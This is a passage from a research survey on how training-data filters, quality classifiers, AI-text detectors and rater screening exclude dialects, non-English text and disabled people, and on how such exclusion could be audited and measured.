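In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt C4 with and without the word list. The other filters had already cut 1.1 billion English pages to 395 million. The list removed another 30 million, which made up 8% of the remaining pages but 21% of the text, because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

In a sample of 100,000 removed pages sorted by topic, only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a small sample checked by hand, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, so most of the removals in that sample fit the list's purpose.

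The largest differences were between varieties of English. A classifier trained on tweets and census data assigned each page to the variety it most resembled. The list removed 42% of the pages classed as African American English, 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English.

Later work makes the 42% harder to interpret. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same classifier on C4 and asked three native speakers of African American English to check a sample of the pages it selected. At every confidence level, the speakers found features of their language in fewer than half of the pages. Many pages were lists of search terms or rappers' names. If such pages contain more blocked words than ordinary writing does, the blocklist removes less everyday African American English than the 42% suggests. However, all the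 grammatical features that Deas and colleagues tracked became rarer after filtering, so the blocklist does remove some.

### Whose writing scores as high quality

A list of banned words can be read directly, but a quality classifier has to be tested to find out which text it scores highly. For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) built a replica of GPT-3's filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers. They compared each school's average score with data about its area.

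Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was modest when the others were held constant. For example, a doubling of local home values was associated with a rise of one percentage point. But the effects add up, and the fitted model implies a gap of about 12 points between an entirely rural area where 20% of adults have degrees and an entirely urban one where 70% do and homes cost four times as much. All the measured characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so a school's location only weakly predicts how its articles will score.

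Subject and style often mattered more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food. Pieces twice as long scored nine points higher, and those that used words such as "I" or "you" scored five points lower. The invented post is short and personal, so it would be at a disadvantage even if it were written in newspaper English.

The filter's scores also had little relation to other measures of quality. News sites with poor records for accuracy scored about as well as reliable ones. For essays from an English test for non-native speakers, the question the essay answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did.

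The school newspaper study covered an unusual kind of text and did not identify individual authors. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) instead used the pages where website owners describe themselves. They extracted occupations, interests and locations from 10.3 million sites, then ran ten quality and language filters on another page from each site.

One test removed the 10% of pages with the lowest quality scores. With a filter like GPT-3's, this cutoff removed 33% of the pages from home inspectors' sites. Filters that used news or Wikipedia as examples of good writing gave high scores to sites on similar subjects, so they partly measured topic.

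Language filters gave low scores to English pages from Asia, even after the researchers accounted for topic and length. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as a page associated with Northern Europe. Some of the low-scoring pages also contained text in another language, while others were in English but included names of people, places or products that the software did not recognise as English.

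The filters generally kept more pages by individuals than by organisations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected organisations to do better because they can pay for professional editing. Perhaps surprisingly, a country's wealth had no significant relationship with its scores.

### Pictures and their descriptions

Image generators learn from pictures paired with text. The text is often alt text, the image descriptions that screen readers read aloud. Many of these descriptions are missing or useless, so developers use CLIP, an OpenAI model, to score how well each one matches its picture.

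In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied the CLIP filter to 12.8 million image-description pairs from a public collection and kept the best-scoring 30%, as the collection's creators had done. English descriptions passed 48% of the time, more often than those in any other language, partly because CLIP was trained mainly on English. Descriptions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than those that mentioned other identities.

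The filter also widened an existing gap between the numbers of men and women. Among about 11,000 pictures with a single face, software classified 42% more as male than as female. After filtering, there were 64% more, although the pass rates for the two groups differed by only 3.8 percentage points.

In a separate analysis of the faces, those classed as Black passed the filter most often and those classed as Asian least often, so the filter did not disadvantage every minority. Software assigned these categories from appearance, and it makes mistakes. The differences could also come from the websites, since some have better descriptions than others.

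### Whether the patterns persist

Audits from 2025 and 2026 show that several of these patterns persist. Deas and colleagues tested 16 newer language, toxicity and quality filters on web text, and 13 were more likely to remove text classed as African American English than text classed as White Mainstream English. The two sets averaged 510 and 785 words or word-parts per text, and this difference in length may explain part of the gap. Most of the filters also gave higher scores to transcripts of natural conversation in African American English than to tweets or song lyrics.

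*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared C4's word list with three other filters on sentences from a 2024 web crawl. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, C4's list flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people (people who are not transgender). A list of slurs flagged sentences that mentioned cisgender people slightly more often. Because these percentages leave out sentences that no filter flagged, they do not show how often sentences about each group are removed overall.

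Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this figure does not estimate how often filters are wrong. The students also differed from each other on 15% of their decisions.

Newer quality classifiers score documents for educational value instead of resemblance to Wikipedia, but style still affects the scores. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) rewrote 100,000 documents in Wikipedia's style. Average scores rose on three classifiers, from 1.19 to 1.49 on one and from just under 1.2 to about 1.6 on the other two. The rewriting may have made some documents clearer, but the facts in the originals could have been just as good.

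Dialect can also affect a filter in ways that spelling mistakes do not. *Not Safe for All* (2026) rewrote prompts for image generators in several dialects and compared the effect with that of a similar number of typing errors. African American English raised one safety filter's flag rate by 19 percentage points more than typing errors did. Indian English had almost no such effect on another filter. These filters screen requests to a finished product, so the result supports a possible cause of the losses in training data but does not measure them.

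None of these audits measured disability. There is good evidence that the invented post's dialect and the word "sex" put it at risk of being filtered out, but no direct evidence on whether mentioning a wheelchair does too.

### Keeping AI-written text out

Developers may also want to exclude AI-written pages, using the kind of detector that companies apply to raters' explanations. The evidence on these detectors comes from tests on collected texts, not from audits of a working training pipeline.

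Tests by Jabarian and Imas showed that commercial detectors can do well on English. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), two of the same detectors flagged none of 200 human-written texts.

Detection can be much harder in other languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that downloadable detectors trained on English wrongly flagged human writing in Kazakh and missed machine-written text. The human texts dated from before ChatGPT, but about a third of those checked by hand were defective, and some may have been machine translations, so the error rates may not apply to carefully written Kazakh. The paper attributes most of the failures to causes that developers could fix, such as cut-offs that were never set using local human writing.

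Setting a filter to remove less human writing also lets more AI text through. *NormDetect* (2026) limited false positives to 0.1%, a rate that would still remove 100,000 of every 100 million pages written by people. Some of the AI-written posts in its test contained look-alike letters from other alphabets to confuse the detector. Converting these letters back caught more of these posts without flagging any more of the human ones. But the detector still missed half of the AI text that had been paraphrased, because paraphrasing leaves no odd letters to correct.

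### Discarded and mislabelled speech

Filtering speech data can exclude people in similar ways. For *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people working on AI at a large technology company. One data scientist described analysing speech recordings, some of which were unintelligible. A colleague said these most likely included speech from users with speech disabilities. Nobody confirmed this, there was no plan for handling such recordings, and the data scientist left them out.

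This is one person's account of one analysis. The recordings may have had other faults, and it is unclear from the interview whether anyone would have used them to train a model. Still, the account shows how easily such a loss could happen unintentionally. If the colleague was right, any measure of how well a product understood its users would have left out some of the users the product understood worst.

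Another interview participant pointed out that complaints may not reveal the problem, because people whose speech a voice product cannot recognize may also be unable to use it to send feedback.

Tang, Li and Wu (2026), in *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, asked people who stutter to help decide how to label their speech. They began with Sep-28k, a widely used collection of more than 28,000 three-second podcast clips. Researchers who stutter had already relabelled 2,621 of these clips, changing the labels on over a quarter of them. The original annotators, who apparently did not stutter, had often marked ordinary speech as stuttering. For example, they marked a prolonged sound in 288 clips where the researchers who stutter heard none, and missed one in only 35 clips.

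Two AI professionals who stutter and two speech-language pathologists, one of whom also stutters, then helped to write new guidelines. Four people who stutter reviewed labels for their own recordings. The guidelines address two common ways of losing stuttered speech:

- Developers often trim silent stretches before training a speech recogniser. But a person may be trying to speak during a silence, which is known as a block. The guidelines warn against this trimming and tell annotators to listen beyond the points where the software says that speech starts and stops.
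- Transcripts usually leave out repeated sounds. The new notation puts them in brackets, as in "[pr-pr-pr-]prepare". A developer can keep the brackets' contents for an exact transcript or delete them for a smooth one, so the same recording serves both purposes.

Even people who stutter sometimes disagreed about whether a pause was a block, and one speaker hesitated over how to label her own. The group therefore proposed that several people review each transcript in turn, because a majority vote would hide these differences. The study had only eight outside participants and did not test whether a speech recogniser trained on the labels would work better.

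### The benefits, and whether they require these losses

Unfiltered web data is a poor alternative because it contains large amounts of boilerplate, pornography and hate speech. Even after filtering, the image collection LAION-5B contained thousands of images of child sexual abuse. It was withdrawn in December 2023 after a researcher found them.

Filtering can also produce better models. Hong and colleagues report that, in tests by the creators of their image collection, the best of the basic filtering methods included CLIP. Those tests mainly covered tasks such as recognising objects in photographs, so they would not show whether a model had become worse at depicting a minority. More filtering does not always improve performance, however. For text, Stranisci and colleagues cite research in which removing toxic pages made models produce less unsafe text but lowered their scores on standard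 tests. Gururangan and colleagues cite another study in which very strict use of GPT-3's quality filter made models worse.

Some removals also benefit the group concerned. The native speakers of African American English who worked with Deas and colleagues judged that C4's word list had removed many texts that were inappropriate or reinforced stereotypes about African Americans. They thought about half of the remaining texts with features of African American English were unlikely to be by native speakers, including marketing posts that imitated the language. Switching off the filter would bring back genuine writing along with more caricatures.

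The word list looks like the easiest filter to improve on, because it ignores context. If Dodge and colleagues' sample is typical, the list removed about 9 million largely sexual pages and 21 million others. Some of the others were probably hateful or obscene, but many could have stayed. Dodge and colleagues recommend not using such lists. A classifier that reads the whole page could keep the invented post, though Deas and colleagues found that newer filters can penalise its dialect too.

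Setting a separate cut-off for each language is a promising change. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that a classifier could still tell better text from worse in languages it had not trained on, although its scores might be higher or lower overall. If so, a single cut-off would treat equally good pages in different languages differently. *propella-1* (2026) also recommends separate cut-offs, after finding that the same processing produced quite different mixes of content in six European languages. But it attributes these differences mainly to what people publish in each language, so keeping the same share of pages from every language could let in more poor pages from some.

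None of the audits compared a model trained on data from a standard filter with one trained on data from a gentler filter, so they cannot show how much performance a developer would lose by using the gentler one. A separate cut-off for a dialect would also be difficult to apply, because the developer would first have to identify the pages written in it. Most of the C4 pages that the standard classifier labelled African American English did not appear to be in that dialect.

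## Who remains among the raters, and what it does to the model

Filters on ratings affect a model by changing whose ratings it learns from. Several developers have described their raters, mostly in papers about early systems, and a few experiments have tested whether different raters produce a different model.

### Published rater pools

The table compares four projects. For InstructGPT, 19 of OpenAI's roughly 40 raters answered an anonymous survey by Ouyang and colleagues. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic surveyed a general group of crowdworkers and a smaller group of "select workers", who received more advanced instructions. Google's *LaMDA* (2022) covers the people who talked with an early chatbot and those who judged whether its answers were safe. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield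 and colleagues recruited people through Prolific to gather a wider range of views.

| Project | Raters described | Countries | Age | Education | Disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 19 | Ten nationalities, mainly Filipino, Bangladeshi and American | 74% under 35 | 89% have a degree | Not in the survey results |
| Anthropic, general | 115 | Not in the survey results | 25% under 35 | 64% have a degree | 92% answered "none" |
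| Anthropic, select | 28 | Not in the survey results | 46% under 35 | 71% have a degree | 89% answered "none" |
| LaMDA, conversations | 106 volunteers, 20 crowdworkers | United States | 62% under 35 | 91% have a degree | 12% reported one |
| LaMDA, safety | 116 | United States | 45% under 35 | 77% have a degree | 15% reported one |
| PRISM | 1,500 | Born in 75 countries | Adults; UK and US samples matched to the census | More educated than the public | Not asked |

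At most ten of Anthropic's 143 workers reported difficulty with hearing, sight, cognition, walking or self-care, and two of them had difficulty seeing. Google also counted medical and mental health conditions, which may explain its higher figures. *Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a World Health Organization estimate that 16% of people have a significant disability. Because the definitions differ, the differences between these figures do not show how many disabled people are missing.

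PRISM links every rating to a profile that covers ten characteristics, including religion and marital status, but not disability. Researchers can use it to compare raters of different ages or faiths, but they cannot tell which raters are disabled.

Seven of the ten nationalities in the InstructGPT survey appear to have had only one respondent each, so a single false positive could have removed a nationality entirely.

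Counting people can also mislead about who shaped the data. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic paid 324 US crowdworkers to try to provoke harmful answers, and about 50 of them produced about 80% of the attacks. Two-thirds of the 324 had a degree, twice the share in the US census, but the share of attacks written by graduates could be quite different.

These figures are a poor guide to the people who rate today's models. Lambert notes that few developers release such details. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that OpenAI's raters became more diverse once users in 193 countries could give feedback. But many of those users never give any, and the number of countries does not show whose ratings the company keeps. Prolific's count of participants assessed for AI evaluation does not show the make-up of that pool either.

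Some recent papers leave the same gap. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) did not collect its raters' demographics and instead quoted 2018 figures for Mechanical Turk workers in general.

### Why a skewed pool does not reveal its cause

Suppose that 7% of the raters behind a dataset are disabled. If 7% of the applicants were disabled, the filters did not change the group's share. But if 16% of the applicants were disabled, and the filters passed 36% of them and 90% of everyone else, the final share would also be 7%. A researcher can tell these cases apart only by counting how many of the applicants were disabled.

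Several other things can shape a pool before or alongside any authenticity filter:

- **Recruitment.** Google used only people in the United States. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Anthropic chose raters who wrote well, expecting them to judge well too. This could exclude a dyslexic person with good judgement.
- **Language.** PRISM includes only people who speak English.
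- **Pay.** Anthropic paid red-team workers on Mechanical Turk $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations and found that they could complete at least two sets an hour. Someone who needed twice as long would have earned half as much per hour and had more reason to stop.
- **Dropout.** When researchers went back to PRISM's 1,500 participants two years later, 530 took part.

Among Anthropic's general workers, 16% were 55 or older, but none of the 28 select workers were. If the select workers had been drawn at random from people like the general group, the chance of getting nobody that old would have been under 1%. So something probably favoured younger people, but the survey cannot show whether it was the selection, the hours, the pay or who wanted the work.

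### Whether the missing people would judge differently

Who remains among the raters, and how that affects the model, depends on the task. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, sort rating tasks into three kinds. Some have an answer anyone can observe, such as how often a name appears in a document, so disagreement is error. Others have clear guidelines but ambiguous cases, such as a blurred photograph. In the most subjective tasks, such as deciding whether a remark is sexist, raters must draw on their own experience, and reasonable people will disagree.

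Losing a group of raters should therefore matter little for counting names and most for subjective tasks. Forcing raters to agree on subjective tasks can also produce strange results. Kraus and Kroll describe researchers who defined television violence so strictly that their raters agreed closely, but their labels put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

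The evidence on disability fits this pattern. In the studies described earlier, disabled and non-disabled people judged ableist comments and image descriptions differently, but their toxicity ratings of other comments were almost the same. These results come from specific tasks and do not show how disabled people's ratings would differ on ordinary chatbot answers about recipes or code.

Work on autism shows how much a rater's judgement can depend on background knowledge. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (Rizvi, 2025) describes AUTALIC, a collection of Reddit sentences that nine people labelled for hostility towards autistic people. One sentence is hard to classify on its own, but in context it refers to the false claim that vaccines cause autism. A rater who had never heard that claim could easily miss the reference.

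In a preliminary study, Rizvi's annotators did not always agree even with their own earlier labels, which she attributes to the task's difficulty. Someone filtering annotators for consistency could mistake this difficulty for carelessness. With only nine annotators, the study is too small to estimate how much autistic and non-autistic people differ in general.

Tang and colleagues argue that AI projects often treat non-disabled people's judgements as the correct ones. Developers have compared sign language systems with hearing interpreters, for example, rather than with deaf signers. If the reference answers come from outsiders, a deaf rater who knows better will appear to be wrong. This is an argument about how such errors arise, and it doesn't measure how common they are.

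Much larger studies have compared other groups. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference on AI, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. These percentages come from a statistical model for ordered ratings and probably describe differences in the odds of a higher rating, so the differences in average scores may be much smaller.

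Ali and colleagues tested whether gender, age, politics and ethnicity affected ratings of five qualities, and found a significant effect in only seven of the 20 combinations. People within each group also disagreed a great deal. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the groups scored between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity. A removed rater's group is therefore a weak guide to that person's opinion.

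The PRISM results are similar. Of 21 models, one rose seven places when Kirk and colleagues counted only African participants, and another fell seven places when they counted only Asian participants. However, random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, so chance may explain part of these shifts.

### Whether the loss matters if judgements are the same

A missing group can matter even if its members would have given the same answers. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can play:

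- As an *extension* of the developer, they apply its standards to more cases than its staff could judge. Removing people who disagree with the developer is then reasonable.
- As *evidence*, they help establish a fact, either about the world or about what a community thinks. The developer then needs people with relevant knowledge, or a sample that resembles the community.
- As an *authority*, they help decide how the model should behave because they represent the public. Their claim to do so depends on random or representative selection.

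A company whose filter removes most screen reader users may lose nothing if the raters' task is to apply its policy on swearing. If the task is to judge whether a screen reader user could follow an answer, the company has lost the raters best able to judge. And if the company says that the public chose its rules, the removal weakens that claim, whatever the missing people would have chosen.

One objection is that raters cannot have authority over a company that hires them and writes their instructions. Coyne replies that organisations can hand over decisions to bodies they have created, as governments do with independent agencies. Companies seldom say they have done this. Coyne finds that technical papers often give only some of the reasons for their choices, or none, which makes it hard to judge whether a filter suits its purpose.

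### From different raters to different models

The simplest way raters can change a product is to choose between finished models. Kirk and colleagues simulated this by drawing people from PRISM's US sample, finding the model they rated highest and checking how everyone else had rated it. Small samples were more likely to pick a model that the wider population liked less. Sampling only men tended to produce worse results for people who were not men.

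The result for ethnicity was less obvious. A sample of 100 White people seemed to pick models that the population as a whole liked better than those picked by a representative sample of 100 people. But non-White people were worse off, which an average over all users would not have shown.

Ali and colleagues went further and trained models. They generated answers to gender-related prompts with a model that had no safety training, then selected 1,761 prompt-answer pairs. Each participant rated five pairs on five qualities, which produced 27,375 ratings.

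The researchers then trained separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, with the same number of ratings from both groups in each comparison. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They repeated the experiment on seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. Its scores agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

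| Training data compared | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences were statistically significant, and the researchers put them at about 3 to 5 percentage points. The differences did not extend to the other quality. For instance, training on women's toxicity ratings had no significant effect on emotional awareness.

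This is good evidence that the choice of raters can change a model, but all seven models learned from the same people. The analysis allows for differences between models, but it cannot show whether another sample of women and men would produce the same gap. The scores are also GPT-4o-mini's ratings of emotional awareness, so a higher score for the model trained on White participants' ratings does not mean that Black users would prefer it.

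The experiment also replaced one group completely with another, while a filter usually removes only part of a group. In the earlier example, four filters cut a group's share from 10% to 6.1%. If the effect on the model were proportional to the change in share, the largest difference in the table would shrink to about 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. A group with more distinctive judgements could have a larger effect, especially on prompts that concern it.

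### What happens when developers discard disagreement

Ali and colleagues also varied how they combined ratings of the same answer. Each answer had about three raters, who gave different scores about 85% of the time. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average | −0.229 |
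| The majority's choice | −0.158 |
| The first rater's score | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting, and six times as much as using only unanimous ratings. The amount of data may explain part of this. If raters disagreed on 85% of the 1,761 answers, the unanimous set contained only about 260. But averaging the scores worked much better than taking the first rater's score, even though both methods should leave one score per answer. This suggests the other raters' scores contained useful information.

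The result does not show that developers should stop removing careless raters. Ali and colleagues used attention checks and did not test what would happen without them. Kraus and Kroll also warn against treating every response as equally valid, because some responses are plainly mistaken even on subjective tasks. Lower toxicity is only one goal, and a model could become less toxic by avoiding subjects that some users want to discuss.

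Technical choices made at least as much difference as the raters' backgrounds. Reducing the five-point scale to two options weakened the effect on toxicity by 0.044, slightly more than the gap between training on women's and men's ratings. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several of the model's answers and reinforces the better ones, reduced it by only 0.020. A developer who changed the filter and the training method at the same time could easily attribute the result to the wrong change.

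### Small effects in other studies

An experiment with InstructGPT's raters found only a small effect from leaving some of them out. Ouyang and colleagues divided the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by raters in the groups they were trained on and 69.6% of choices by raters who were left out. Excluding a fifth of the raters therefore lowered accuracy on those raters' choices by less than three percentage points.

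That is reassuring about raters who go missing at random. But everyone in the experiment had passed OpenAI's screening, which favoured people who agreed with its researchers. Those who failed might have been harder to predict.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on some of the people who had supplied the training data. The 530 returning PRISM participants, from 52 countries, talked to four models without knowing which was which. One model had learned each participant's own preferences, and another had learned from the pooled ratings of all PRISM participants. People preferred both to a standard model, but the personalised model was only slightly better than the pooled one.

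So most of the benefit came from training on a varied group, not from tailoring the model to each person. Losing a few raters could therefore do little harm, but the study does not show how well the pooled model would have served people whose ratings a filter had deleted, because it had learned from the participants' own ratings along with everyone else's. The pooled model may also have adapted to people indirectly, because different people ask different questions. People who had dropped out since the first study could not report whether the model suited them.

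The study also tested whether AI could stand in for missing people by having GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's profile. GPT-4o ranked the four models in roughly the same order as the real participants, but it predicted individual judgements far less accurately than people's own consistency would allow. The simulated users were also more alike than the real ones. A developer who used simulations in place of removed raters could therefore get the overall ranking right but still lose the unusual opinions.

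In Sana and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on a representative panel did clearly better than the unweighted one, a larger effect than other studies found. But they tested only one panel, so the result does not cancel out those smaller effects.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures how a filter's false positives affect a trained model. Tests of CAPTCHAs and bot checks measure wrongful removal but do not include model training. Ali and colleagues trained models on feedback from different groups but did not vary the filter. Ghafouri and colleagues found that a filter reversed 18.6% of harm verdicts, but this does not show how a trained model's behaviour would change.

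A study that connected these steps would have to work roughly as follows:

1. Recruit people whom the researchers know to be genuine, including many from the groups at risk. If a filter wrongly flags 15% of screen reader users, 300 of them would supply only about 45 false positives.
2. Let everyone finish and pay them all. Run the filter in the background, and record its decisions without acting on them.
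3. Add a known number of fake contributions from AI agents and random clickers, so that the study can also measure the filter's benefits.
4. Train several models on each version of the data, starting from different random seeds, since two training runs can differ by chance.
5. Ask new people to compare the models, including members of the affected groups who have not had to pass the same filter.

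Four versions of the data would separate the main effects:

| Version | Training data |
|---|---|
| A | Everything, including the fakes |
| B | Only what passes the filter |
| C | B plus the genuine ratings that the filter wrongly removed |
| D | B plus the same number of extra ratings from genuine people who passed |

Comparing A with B would show whether filtering improves the model overall. C and D contain the same amount of data, so comparing them would show whether it matters who the filter wrongly removes. Comparing only B with C would not be enough, since C might do better just because it has more ratings.

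The prompts would need to be chosen as carefully as the raters, because a set of general questions could hide a loss in quality that appears when someone asks how to use a website without a mouse. The researchers should report separate results for such prompts and for each affected group, as well as the average.

A cheaper first step would be to train only reward models and test how well each predicts the choices of people the filter removed. Ouyang and colleagues' experiment could serve as a template, with people the filter wrongly removed in place of a random fifth of the raters. It would show whether filtering had made the reward model worse at predicting these people's preferences, but not whether users would notice a difference in the finished product.

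The full study would have to be large. If people preferred model C to model D 55% of the time, about 780 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If they preferred it 52% of the time, the study would need about 4,900. Detecting a difference that small within the affected group would take about 4,900 comparisons from that group alone. If 4,900 comparisons split evenly between the two models, the result would be consistent with a true preference of up to about 51.4% for either one. That range does not account for chance differences between training runs.

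## Finding and reducing wrongful exclusion

An operator normally sees only how many contributions a filter flags. To learn how many of those came from genuine people, the operator has to keep the contributions the filter removes and test the filter on people known to be genuine.

### How to audit a filter

An audit has four steps:

1. Keep every removed record, along with the name of the filter, its score and the reason for removal. Where possible, let people finish before applying the filter, as Pew did.
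2. Recruit people known to be genuine and run all the filters on them. Include users of screen readers, dictation, switches and magnifiers, and mobile users on shared addresses. They should use their own devices and connections, since a laboratory's equipment could hide the problem.
3. Report the false positive rate for each group, with a confidence interval, for each filter and for the whole series.
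4. Repeat the main analysis with every filter on, with every filter off, and with each one switched off in turn.

The operator must have some way other than the filters to confirm that the test participants are genuine. For example, it could recruit them through disability organisations or meet them on a call.

Confidence intervals matter because the groups are small. If a filter flags 20 of 200 screen reader users and 6 of 200 other people, the rates are 10% (95% interval about 6.6% to 14.9%) and 3% (about 1.4% to 6.4%). If it flagged 2 of only 20 screen reader users, the rate would still be 10%, but the interval would be about 3% to 30%.

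The number of people needed depends on the two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, that the test should tell apart. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

[1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people, where *p̄* is the average of the two rates.

| False positive rates to tell apart | Genuine people needed in each group |
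|---|---|
| 3% and 15% | about 90 |
| 3% and 10% | about 194 |
| 3% and 5% | about 1,500 |

A more cautious test for small counts requires about 220 group members instead of 194. If earlier data has established the 3% rate for everyone else, about 100 are enough. Comparing four groups with everyone else makes a false alarm more likely, and the standard correction raises the requirement from 194 to about 275 per group. If 1% of people in an ordinary panel use a screen reader, the panel would need about 19,400 members to include 194 screen reader users, so operators will usually have to recruit them directly.

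If the operator also tests the filter on known fakes, it can estimate how many genuine people the filter has removed from its real data. Let N be the number of contributions, F the number flagged, *f* the false positive rate and *s* the sensitivity. The number of genuine contributions is then

(*s*N − F) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose a filter flags 125 of 1,000 contributions, and in tests it had a false positive rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 80%. The formula gives 900 genuine contributions, so the filter wrongly flagged about 45, or 5% of them. The estimate will be wrong if real cheats are harder to catch than the fakes in the test.

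With four filters, the fourth step requires six versions of the analysis. If a result changes when a filter is switched off, the cause could be the return of genuine people, fakes, or both, and the error rates from the test help to tell which. If switching off one filter changes nothing, another filter may be removing the same people, so the operator should also count how many people each filter removes that the others don't.

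### Recording disability without exposing people

An operator can report error rates for disabled people only if it knows who is disabled. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats information about disability as health data, which organisations may process only under specific exceptions, such as explicit consent.

W3C notes that disabled people are generally reluctant to reveal a disability online unless they have their own reasons to. It says they also usually strongly oppose proposals for a separate register of disabled users, which could stigmatise them. People do sometimes disclose a disability when they get something in return. For example, Bookshare, a US service that provides accessible books, is open only to people with documented print disabilities.

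A site could infer disability from device signals instead of asking about it, but that would create a worse problem. For example, it could guess that someone who never moves a mouse uses a screen reader. The guess would be wrong for a sighted person who prefers the keyboard. If it were right, the company would hold information that the person had chosen not to give, and on a platform for paid work, the same company may decide whether that person gets more tasks.

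It is safer to ask only audit volunteers, and to ask which tools they use instead of what condition they have. An outside researcher could run the test and give the operator only group totals, leaving out groups so small that the totals might identify someone. But volunteers may be more confident with technology than other disabled people, so the audit could underestimate the error rate. Shared addresses are easier because an operator can classify them without asking anyone, as Cloudflare did.

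### Keeping, reviewing and restoring contributions

Once someone has contributed, an operator has several alternatives to deletion.

| Alternative | Cost | Who still loses out |
|---|---|---|
| Flag the record but keep it | Storage, and more work for everyone who uses the data | People whose flagged answers a later user deletes anyway |
| Give flagged records less weight | More fakes influence the result | Genuine people who count for less than others |
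| Have staff review flags | Staff time | People whose way of working the reviewer misunderstands |
| Let people appeal | Staff time, and some successful appeals by cheats | People who never learn of the flag or cannot face the process |

Giving flagged records less weight is a compromise between deleting them and keeping them at full weight. In the example with 125 flags, deleting the flagged records leaves 855 genuine contributions and 20 fakes, so fakes make up 2.3% of the data. Keeping every record at full weight would raise that share to 10%. If each flagged record counts as one fifth of a contribution, the share is 4%, and the 45 wrongly flagged people together count as nine.

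Reviewing all 125 flags at five minutes each would take more than ten hours and could restore at most 45 genuine contributions. An operator with thousands of flags could instead review a random sample of 100, which would estimate the filter's precision to within about ten percentage points. Reviewers need evidence that can show whether a contribution is genuine. If they see only a pasted answer, they may mistake dictated text for chatbot output, as the filter did.

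People can appeal a decision only if they know about it. Prolific participants know when their work is rejected and can dispute it, but people silently turned away by a prescreening service don't know there is a decision to appeal. The number of successful appeals is also a poor measure of a filter's errors, because many people will not appeal.

### A second route past a check

People who never get past a CAPTCHA haven't contributed anything that could be restored, so they need another way to gain access. hCaptcha, a company that supplies CAPTCHAs, offers two. One is a text question, which appears only if the site has enabled it. The other is a cookie that a disabled user gets by registering an email address. When the user later encounters an hCaptcha test, the service may let them through automatically or give them an accessible challenge.

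Users must set the cookie on each device and sign in again periodically, and privacy settings or ad blockers can stop it working. *CAPTCHA*, an article on AppleVis, a site for blind users of Apple products, criticises the process as convoluted and the cookie for expiring after 24 hours. Gutsell (2022) told a web accessibility mailing list that the cookie made him nervous and asked who would see the information.

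A code or a prompt on a phone can fail too. In *Broken Access*, Akanda, Mahdad and Saxena (2025) tested 12 login methods with six screen readers. They recorded what each screen reader said, transcribed the recording with software and compared the transcript with the text on the screen. The similarity was over 74% for ordinary text, but for login instructions it was below 50% in 22 of 33 combinations of method and screen reader. No blind people took part, so the scores do not show how many would have failed to log in, but they suggest that sites should test a second route as carefully as the first.

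Removing a second way to verify identity can do serious harm. In early 2025, the US Social Security Administration ended identity checks by phone for many services. People then had to verify themselves online, often with a selfie and a photographed document, or visit an office. In 35 states, more than 10% of older people would have had to travel over 45 miles to an office, according to a policy group cited in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (Oommen and Sharma, 2026). After protests, the agency exempted applications for disability benefits and Medicare from the office visit.

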